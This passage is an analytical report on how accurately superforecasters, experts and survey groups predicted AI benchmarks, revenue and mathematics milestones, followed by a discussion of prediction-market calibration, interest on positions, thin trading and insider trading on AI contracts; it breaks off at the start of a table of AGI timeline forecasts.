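From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, as well as nearer events that might help in judging those threats. Participants earned rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved others' forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

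The AI questions surprised everyone, but superforecasters most. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Record score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Record score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Record score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
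| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Some superforecasters seem to have missed that the record MATH score had just jumped from 7% to 50%. In the first stage, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, as some participants began to cite the failed Hypermind forecasts as a warning.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

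In each case the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The tournament shows that cautious forecasts about new technology did badly on AI and fairly well on energy. It doesn't show that superforecasters lack skill or that experts are generally better.

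Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. It was perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but not better than extending the trend.

The formulas had an advantage, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that extends trends would also have failed on MATH in early 2022, when the record had barely moved. Still, a forecaster who departs from the trend should have a specific reason, because departures in this tournament did not, on the whole, improve forecasts.

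The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But it found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters came much closer in a survey run by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

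As a group, they therefore expected fast progress, and few panels of experts or members of the public would give similar answers. The reward was mostly a place on a public leaderboard. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2026 forecasts appeared earlier, came third.

The table's last column covers the people who also gave an 80% range, meaning a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
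|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
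| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result. That is almost exactly right, but everyone was forecasting the same five numbers, so the hundreds of forecasts are not independent evidence. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the share of ranges that contained that result may be out of date.

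A median forecast close to the result can hide problems in the measurement. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and the work of human experts scores 1. The result of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had published scores for newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have done better. Some people also forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the average of the best scores thought possible on the seven tasks, probably without checking whether the test had a ceiling.

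### Why some forecasts missed

Forecasters' largest miss on a benchmark was on Cybench. Some cited only the difficulty of the tasks and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because strong results in hacking contests might attract unwelcome attention. This was reasonable to consider, since published scores depend partly on what companies choose to release, but these forecasters gave it too much weight.

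Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They reasoned that companies were training their models specifically for the test and that scores tend to rise quickly through the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI accepts both arguments and can't fully explain why the record stopped at 81%. Faulty problems probably make up only 5–10% of the test, and between them, models have solved 87% of the problems.

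The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost perfect, partly because it combined answers with opposite errors. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median was about 30% below the eventual result before that news and about 10% above it afterward, so combining the two groups partly canceled out their errors. One of Epoch AI's own researchers had expected a score clearly above 50%, and thought even 75% reasonable, because three-quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below.

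The starting figure and the result also came from different tests. OpenAI reported the 24% itself, while Epoch AI's highest measurement of o3 was 18.7%. A forecaster who expected a 16-point rise should have predicted 40% starting from OpenAI's figure and about 35% starting from Epoch AI's.

Revenue surprised forecasters more than any benchmark did. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was OpenAI's revenue rate from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true rate was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure could therefore explain about half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, when many forecasters had written that they expected it to double or triple.

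Misunderstanding of the question may have played a small part. The question concerned the annualized revenue rate in December, not total revenue for the year. Of 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used the annualized rate and two clearly used the total. The other 22 explanations were too vague to tell.

### Risk levels and a void question

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger level it assigned to its models in four areas. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework had four levels, from low to critical.

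| Area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so nobody could say what level its models would have reached. Forecasters who had studied how well AI changes people's minds gained no advantage from that knowledge. The other three questions also depended on how OpenAI classified its own models.

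The medians on those three questions have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Almost two-thirds of the total penalty comes from the biological and chemical question. A model met OpenAI's high level if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help someone with basic training create a known one. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also didn't expect models to give non-experts much useful help, and GPT-5.2 appears to have given it. Epoch AI considers this underestimate the main reason for the miss, and notes that in another study, superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated the same kind of help.

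### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The LEAP panel's forecasts of AI mathematics look poor in hindsight, but their official scores may still be good. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from 30% to 81%.

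OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof a year later, and Scientific American described it as the second solution to a Millennium Prize problem. In substance, AI did in 2026 what the median expert had thought only somewhat more likely than not to happen by 2040.

A skeptical mathematician on the panel contrasted the Olympiad, where gifted students spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, with problems that can take up an entire career. Other skeptics thought that language models could apply existing methods but not develop new concepts, or noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years. But some experts argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, and that Navier–Stokes might yield to AI-assisted numerical work. Their argument now looks much stronger than the one based on the 25-year record,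 which covers a period when only people were working on the problems.

The panel's figures for 2027 are low partly because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this delay let him put the chance for 2027 at 2% almost without thinking about AI. He gave 40% for 2030, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said his company was close to a solution, and 80% for 2040.

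The table is based on the assumptions that the Clay Institute accepts one of the 2026 proofs before the end of 2030 and that the question's panel of five mathematicians agrees that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the proof would probably have been impossible without it.

| Deadline | Ruling | Experts' median | Brier score | Mayland | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.0004 |
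| 2030 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 2040 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |

The forecasts for 2027 will therefore score almost perfectly, although AI produced a proof more than a year before that deadline. Some people gave low numbers because of the two-year rule, while others overlooked the rule and were right for the wrong reason, because they simply doubted AI. Both groups will get the same scores, so only their written explanations can distinguish them.

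AI researchers had been even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem of this kind was about 2054 (cited in Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The LEAP experts' answers imply a 50% chance by about 2037, if their probability rises steadily between 2030 and 2040. The LEAP experts had seen eight more months of progress, including the first Olympiad gold scores, which may explain some of the difference. The wording of the questions may also explain some of it.

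### Early results for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest collected new forecasts for 2026, with submissions closing on 25 January. The questions again cover benchmark scores and revenue, along with public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Nobody can score the forecasts until the year is over.

Many of the LEAP panel's 2025 forecasts already look too low. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert expected a record of 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd puts the record at 94% by September 2026, while only about 23% of the experts had expected even 90% by 2030. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

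Todd is on the panel and made some of these mistakes himself. In 2025 he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, a level AI passed before the end of 2025. He gives two reasons. He wasn't sure the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though it is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, since the odds of a correct answer roughly double in both cases.

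*AI 2027* described much faster progress than most forecasts did, and it overestimated the pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and Todd gives a later range of 70–90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

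Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may have been too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not have had large effects on employment or economic output by now.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. The evidence supports him on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, but forecasters overestimated computing power, research papers, SWE-bench scores and public concern about technology. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 review of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

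The underestimates are also not fully independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and helped to win the Olympiad gold. If the probabilities in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament refer to progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions. With four independent questions, an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times, and one as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25. If all four outcomes were a single surprise, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The true chances lie somewhere between these figures, so the superforecasters' record is fairly strong evidence that they were too cautious, while the experts' record could plausibly be bad luck.

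The choice of questions affects accuracy too. Researchers usually write benchmarks that current models fail, and AI companies then work to raise the scores. The questions are also about the best score by any company, which is easy to underestimate. If five companies each have an independent 20% chance of reaching a threshold, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. A forecaster who thinks mainly about the typical model will forecast too low, even if they understand the technology well.

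Checking forecasts before their deadlines adds another bias, similar to the one described earlier for questions with open dates. By October 2026, Todd could show that a FrontierMath forecast of 75% for 2030 was too low, but nobody could yet show that a forecast for 2030 was too high. The FrontierMath forecasts still missed, but early misses shouldn't be treated as a fair sample.

A good record on benchmarks may not carry over to other subjects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then develop into agents, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed. In the AI Digest survey, too, forecasters made their largest proportional errors on revenue and public opinion, where they had less data to extrapolate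 from.

Forecasts depend heavily on who takes part. The AI Digest group expected rapid progress and was close on most benchmarks, while superforecasters in 2022 and AI researchers in 2024 expected much slower progress than occurred. Within the AI Digest survey, though, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than people who expected it later, and the difference was small enough to be chance. The AI Futures Project notes that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest human-level AI around 2030, the group's median date, but people who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about as well and could cite their accuracy as support for their own dates.

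Forecasts about a year ahead seem to have improved. The table compares median forecasts with results by dividing the odds of the actual score by the odds of the forecast score. A value of 1 is a perfect forecast, and a value above 1 is an underestimate.

| Group and benchmark | Time ahead | Forecast | Result | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH | About 10 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
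| Hypermind, MMLU | About 10 months | 57.1% | 68% | 1.6 |
| AI Digest, Cybench | About a year | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| AI Digest, OSWorld | About a year | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| AI Digest, FrontierMath | About a year | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| AI Digest, SWE-bench Verified | About a year | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| LEAP experts, FrontierMath | About five years | 75% | 94% after about one year | 5.2 so far |

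Measured this way, the SWE-bench overestimate of only 7 percentage points was as large as the underestimate on OSWorld. The AI Digest results are close to balanced, with a geometric mean ratio of 1.3. Different people made these forecasts about different tests, so the improvement may come from the choice of participants or from a year without a jump as large as the one on MATH.

Suppose Ana sees a median forecast of 60% for a benchmark score a year from now. Correcting it by the average AI Digest error gives 66%, and correcting it by the Hypermind error on MATH gives 91%. She should start with 66% and widen her range upward, because the smaller correction uses more benchmarks and more recent evidence. For a forecast five years ahead, the LEAP experts' FrontierMath median suggests a larger correction, but that is one benchmark in an unusually fast year for AI mathematics.

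## What market prices show about calibration

Exchanges record every trade, so researchers can compare far more market prices than tournament forecasts with actual outcomes. Very few of these trades are about AI, but studies of them still help in interpreting AI prices, because they show that prices tend to be less reliable as probabilities when an event is unlikely or its deadline is far off.

### From a price to a probability

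Le measures calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket by fitting a formula to groups of trades:

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the price in dollars, P is how often the event happened, and logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, x / (1 − x). If a is 0 and b is 1, events happen as often as their prices imply. If a is negative, they happen less often than that at every price. If a is close to 0 and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so likely events cost too little and unlikely ones too much. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias. If b is below 1 instead, prices are too extreme.

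On Kalshi, the average calibration slope, b, rises from 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closes to 1.32 more than a month before. Suppose the intercept, a, is 0, b is 1.32 and the price is 70 cents. The price implies odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Raising those odds to the power 1.32 gives 3.06, which is a probability of 3.06 / 4.06, or 75%, so the price is about 5 points too low.

The average combines subjects with very different values of b. More than a month before closing, b was 0.96 for entertainment, 1.36 for crypto and 1.74 for sports. The table sets a to 0 to convert prices into probabilities.

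| Price | Entertainment (b = 0.96) | Average (b = 1.32) | Sports (b = 1.74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 30 cents | 31% | 25% | 19% |
| 50 cents | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70 cents | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| 90 cents | 89% | 95% | 98% |

If a were −0.2 instead of 0, the average figure for a 70-cent price would fall from 75% to 71%.

Le's six subjects don't include technology. On Polymarket, contracts on technology launches fall into an "Other" group that also includes celebrity events and meme markets and makes up 42.5% of the markets. A trader can't safely apply the average slope of 1.32 to an AI contract, because when Le left a whole subject out of the fitting and predicted its slopes from the rest, the predictions were poor.

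### Cheap contracts lose money even near the deadline

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined 313,972 Kalshi prices from the ten days before contracts closed. Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average, including fees. Those who paid more than 50 cents earned a small profit.

Small errors in probability can cause losses this large. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time instead of 5%, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average, while buyers of a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gain only about 3%. The average contract lost about 20% before fees, even though every dollar one trader loses goes to another, because the average counts a 5-cent contract as much as a 95-cent one, and the percentage losses on low-priced contracts are much larger than the percentage gains on high-priced ones.

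"Makers", who post offers, lost about 10% on the average contract, while "takers", who accept offers posted by others, lost 31%. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. The bias looked weaker in the first months of 2025 than in 2024.

Jonathan Becker, who collected the data Le used, also studied how money moves between makers and takers on Kalshi in 2026. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders buy too many Yes shares in markets that mostly settle No. Many AI milestone questions ask whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, so they could easily attract the same kind of buyer.

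The evidence from Polymarket is less consistent. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved. They averaged the results in three ways.

| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
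|---|---|---|
| Every contract | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Every event | +4.1% | +0.4% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one contract for each candidate in an election. Cheap contracts did worse in events with many contracts and in events where people spent the most on them. Counting every event equally gives those events less weight and turns the loss into a gain. The loss per dollar is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −47% to +8%.

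A negative average return doesn't prove that prices were too high on average. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and never wins, and another costs 8 cents and wins 10% of the time. The first price is 1 percentage point too high and the second is 2 points too low, so on average the prices are half a point too low. But the returns are −100% and +25%, for an average loss of 37.5%. Similarly, when every Polymarket contract is counted equally, shares under 10 cents won 0.24 points more often than their prices implied but still lost money. For someone who wants a probability, the 0.24-point gap matters more than the 6.3% loss.

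### The little evidence on technology contracts

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe report results for technology but not for AI separately. The technology category had 3,656 resolved contracts and about 1% of the money in their sample. Purchases below 10 cents lost 20.7% when every contract counted equally (interval −35.7% to −5.6%) and 18.9% when every dollar counted equally, though the second interval includes zero (−42.3% to +4.5%). Purchases at 90 cents or more earned about 0.8% with either weighting.

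An average loss of 20.7% on a contract that costs 5 cents means that it wins about 4% of the time. At 95 cents, an average gain of 0.8% means that it wins about 96% of the time. Both prices are within about one percentage point of the actual win rate, so a journalist who reports them as probabilities makes only a small mistake, even though the 5-cent contract is a poor bet for its buyer.

These figures aren't enough to establish whether AI prices are calibrated. Distinguishing a 4% frequency from a 5% one takes about 1,900 independent contracts at that price. The technology contracts come from only about a thousand events, and contracts in the same event often depend on each other, since at most one company can have the top model. Larger errors near the middle of the range are easier to detect, but distinguishing 70% from 75% still takes about 340 independent contracts.

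Kalshi also has few technology questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested language models on a random sample of 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Only one was in the science and technology category, though some of the 30 questions about companies may have concerned AI. Metaculus's record on AI questions, described earlier, isn't evidence about market prices because nobody trades there.

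Correcting AI market prices for the favorite-longshot bias could also make forecasts less accurate. The bias implies that a 10-cent contract usually deserves a probability below 10%. But when tournament forecasters missed badly on AI mathematics and benchmarks, they had usually given too little probability to fast progress. A trader who read a 10-cent price as a 5% probability might therefore be adjusting in the wrong direction.

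### Why a distant contract can stay mispriced

A contract that resolves in five years ties up a trader's money until then. At 4% interest a dollar grows to $1.22 in that time, so a guaranteed dollar in five years is worth only 82 cents today. This makes some wrong prices unprofitable to correct.

Suppose Ana is sure an AI milestone has a 10% chance of happening within five years. A Yes share will pay her 10 cents on average, which is worth 8.2 cents today, so she buys Yes only if it costs less than that. A No share will pay her 90 cents on average, which is worth 74 cents today, so she buys No only if it costs less than that, which means Yes has to cost more than 26 cents. If Yes costs between 8 and 26 cents, she does better by leaving her money in the bank, even if she is sure the price is wrong.

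Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived this band in general form. If R is what a dollar grows to by the time the contract resolves, a trader who believes the probability is q doesn't trade at any price between

q / R and 1 − (1 − q) / R

The width of the band is 1 − 1/R whatever the probability. Its position changes, though.

| True probability | No profitable correction over five years |
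|---|---|
| 10% | 8 to 26 cents |
| 50% | 41 to 59 cents |
| 90% | 74 to 92 cents |

Nearly all of the band lies above the true probability for an unlikely event and below it for a likely one. Traders' beliefs determine where in the band the price ends up. Suppose Yes costs 15 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 25% chance expects to turn 15 cents into 25, a gain of 67%, and buys. Someone who gives it a 2% chance would have to pay 85 cents for a No share worth 98 cents on average, a gain of 15%. The bank pays 22%, so the skeptic stays out and the price stays too high.

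Reversing the calculation gives the range of beliefs compatible with a price. At 15 cents, anyone who puts the probability between 0% and 18% has no reason to trade. At 30 cents, the range is 15% to 36%. The forum post *no the polymarket price does not mean we can immediately* makes the same point and notes that the range widens with higher interest rates and later dates. A price below 18 cents on a five-year contract therefore gives almost no information about whether the event is unlikely or impossible.

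Page and Clemen tested the prediction on 1,787 markets and more than 500,000 trades, mostly from the former exchange Intrade. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to the deadline but significantly biased toward 50 cents further from it. Only traders willing to accept a low return could profit from the errors.

But interest doesn't explain the whole bias. In Le's data, a 70-cent price more than a month ahead corresponds to a probability of about 75%. At 4% a year, lost interest would take almost two years to cancel the profit from a gap that large, and most Kalshi contracts are much shorter than that. Bürgi and colleagues studied contracts within ten days of closing, when 4% annual interest is worth about a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

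Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested the idea by looking at shared collateral, which Polymarket allows in some events where only one outcome can win. In a market on which of three companies will have the best model, a trader could create one Yes share in each company for $1 instead of tying up $3. If the cost of tying up money kept cheap shares overpriced, buyers of those shares should lose less in events with shared collateral. They lost slightly more, 7.8% compared with 5.9% in other events. The events differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

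In an extreme example, *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) reports that a Manifold market once gave a 30% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, and attributes the price to locked-up capital. Someone certain that humanity would survive could have bought No at 70% and waited about six years for a gain of 43%, or roughly 6% a year. A good trader can probably earn play money much faster on questions that resolve next week. Yes buyers could not collect if they won, so they could profit only by selling early. The price was therefore a very poor guide to the probability.

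### What interest on positions changes

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. According to the trading site Quantcha, Kalshi pays 3.25% on all positions, and Polymarket pays 4% on a small selection of its markets.

The exchanges pay interest on the current value of a position, not on what the trader paid for it. A trader who reinvests the interest in the same shares therefore has 17% more of them after five years at 3.25%, whatever happens to the price. This makes the payout from one original share worth 96 cents today instead of 82. The table shows how this changes the band for an event with a 10% chance.

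| Years to wait | Interest on the position | Return available elsewhere | No profitable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4% | 9.6 to 13.5 cents |
| 5 | None | 4% | 8.2 to 26.0 cents |
| 10 | None | 4% | 6.8 to 39.2 cents |
| 5 | 3.25% | 4% | 9.6 to 13.2 cents |
| 5 | 3.25% | 8% | 8.0 to 28.1 cents |

With interest, the five-year contract behaves much like a one-year contract without it. But the benefit disappears for someone who expects to earn 8% a year elsewhere, perhaps from shares (last row). Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, raises this objection and adds that a trader who loses forfeits the whole stake, unlike a holder of government bonds. An exchange could also lower the rate or stop paying interest long before a contract on AI in 2031 resolves.

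When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no contract longer than a year and a half had both opened and resolved since interest payments began. Maresca therefore simulated markets with language models as traders, giving each the same information whether the answer was four days or two years away. Without interest, the longer wait added a bias of 0.72 percentage points and cut the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 75% to 17%. Interest raised the share back to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy.

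The simulated bias is much smaller than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Maresca takes from Page and Clemen's study of real markets. Language models may be more disciplined traders than people, as other experiments with simulated markets have suggested. If people also overpay for cheap contracts because they enjoy betting on long shots, paying interest will not stop them. The increase in participation seems the more believable result, since it follows from arithmetic about returns.

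Manifold has tried lending traders back part of their stake. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that this helps less than interest does, because the loan is always smaller than the stake. The rest of the stake stays tied up until the market resolves.

### Thin trading and hedging

*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of events on Polymarket had 64% of the trading volume, and the top 1% of accounts had 79%. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* examined who posts the offers in 600 markets. In the typical market, offers were as concentrated as if about 32 equally active accounts had posted them, but one to three accounts dominated some niche markets.

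In a market that thin, a small purchase can move the displayed probability a long way. Suppose the highest bid for Yes is 34 cents, and traders offer 200 shares at 40 cents, 300 at 48, and no more below 60. Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37%. Ben buys all 500 of the cheaper shares for $224. The gap between 34 and 60 cents is now too wide for Polymarket to use the midpoint, so it displays the price of the last trade, 48%. Anyone who still thinks the probability is 37% can profit by selling to the next buyer, but on a quiet AI contract that buyer may not arrive for days.

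Heavier trading makes this kind of accident less likely, but Bürgi and colleagues found the favorite-longshot bias at every level of trading volume. On Polymarket, cheap shares lost 29% in the markets with the most earlier trading and 4% to 7% in the others.

Some people also trade to protect themselves against an outcome, so the price can differ from every trader's estimate of the probability. A programmer might think an AI milestone has a 10% chance of happening and would halve their income. Under the logarithmic utility described earlier, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. The programmer would pay up to 18 cents for a first Yes share, because 0.1 × 2 / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9) is 0.18. An investor with the same 10% belief whose wealth would double if the milestone happened would pay only about 5 cents.

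Hedging has probably had little effect on the prices of AI contracts so far. To replace $50,000 of lost income, the programmer would need 50,000 Yes shares, and total trading in the FrontierMath contract described earlier was only $58,279. Contracts on the rental price of Nvidia's chips are a more natural hedge, because a company that rents thousands of chips sees its bill rise and fall with the index the contracts track.

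### Insiders

Employees of AI companies often know release dates and test scores before the public does. The companies' rush to stop staff from betting, mentioned earlier, shows that they took the risk seriously but doesn't prove that any particular employee placed a bet.

The argument for letting insiders trade is that they make prices more accurate. Suppose an employee knows that a model will be released on Thursday, and a contract on a release this week costs 30 cents. The employee buys 2,000 shares at an average of 55 cents, until the price reaches 80. The price's squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.04, and everyone who looks at the market learns that a release is likely. The employee also makes $900, all of it from the people who sold the shares.

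Insiders also cost other traders money, because market makers adjust their prices to avoid losses. Suppose that 10% of a contract's traders know the answer, the rest buy or sell at random, and Yes and No are equally likely. Insiders buy Yes only when the answer is Yes, so when someone buys Yes, the chance of Yes rises to 55%. To break even, a market maker has to charge 55 cents for a Yes share and can pay only 45 cents for one. An ordinary trader who buys a share then pays 5 cents more than it is worth. If 30% of traders are insiders, the prices become 65 and 35 cents, and many ordinary traders will probably leave.

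Bartlett found part of this pattern on Kalshi. In "single-name" markets, which depend on one person or company, trades moved prices in a way that suggests more inside knowledge than in broad markets. But the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider, and makers earned twice as much per contract. Bartlett attributes this to ordinary traders, who overbet on Yes and lose enough to cover what makers lose to insiders. A question about OpenAI's next release also depends on one company, so an employee's trading profit would most likely come from enthusiasts who buy Yes.

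The benefit also depends on what the insider knows. Learning on Tuesday that a model will come out on Thursday is of little use to most people. Early news that an unreleased model has scored 88% on FrontierMath would be much more useful, to governments as well as to traders. But an employee who traded on that score might have to wait months to be paid, so insiders have a stronger incentive to trade on imminent release dates, even though that information is less useful to the public.

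Insiders can sometimes change the result as well. Page and Clemen cite research by Ottaviani and Sørensen on markets, such as those inside firms, where participants have some influence over the outcome and can therefore gain by altering it. A manager who has bet against a release by Friday could postpone it until Monday. The price would turn out to be accurate, but only because the manager had delayed the release to win the bet.

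Prices can also improve without confidential information. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that found a small group of consistently skilled Polymarket traders. Prices tended to become more accurate after they traded. The argument for insider trading looks weak for contracts on release dates, because the public gets the news a few days early while ordinary traders lose money and companies lose control of their plans. The argument is stronger for contracts on capabilities that companies keep secret, though the objection that insiders can influence the result still applies.

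Bans on insider trading are hard to enforce on an exchange where people trade under pseudonyms, so some insiders are probably present. Trade size is not a reliable way to spot them. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices were less accurate in trades of more than 100 contracts (b = 1.74) than in single-contract trades (b = 1.19). The direction of trading may be a better clue, since Bartlett found that one-sided trading predicted losses for makers in single-name markets but not in broad ones. If buyers suddenly push up the price of one company's release without any public news, the move deserves some weight, unless the market is so thin that one person could have caused it with a few hundred dollars.

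## Forecasts of AGI that cannot yet be scored

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Those published in 2026 give dates from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters define AGI differently.

The latest date comes from the LEAP panel. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it was that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means roughly a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work at a limited cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

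The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives at all, so the overall chances are lower. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all, gives it a 40% chance by 2050. The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which become 20% and 60%. On these figures, AGI doesn't become more likely than not until around 2057.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

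Earlier in 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a small forecasting group, estimated when an AI would be much better than the best person at every cognitive task. Their individual medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Sentinel reported the middle one, 2031, rather than the average, 2036. Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026) that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI to about 2028.

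The Metaculus dates are from July 2026, before most of these revisions.

| Forecast | Milestone | Assumption | Date |
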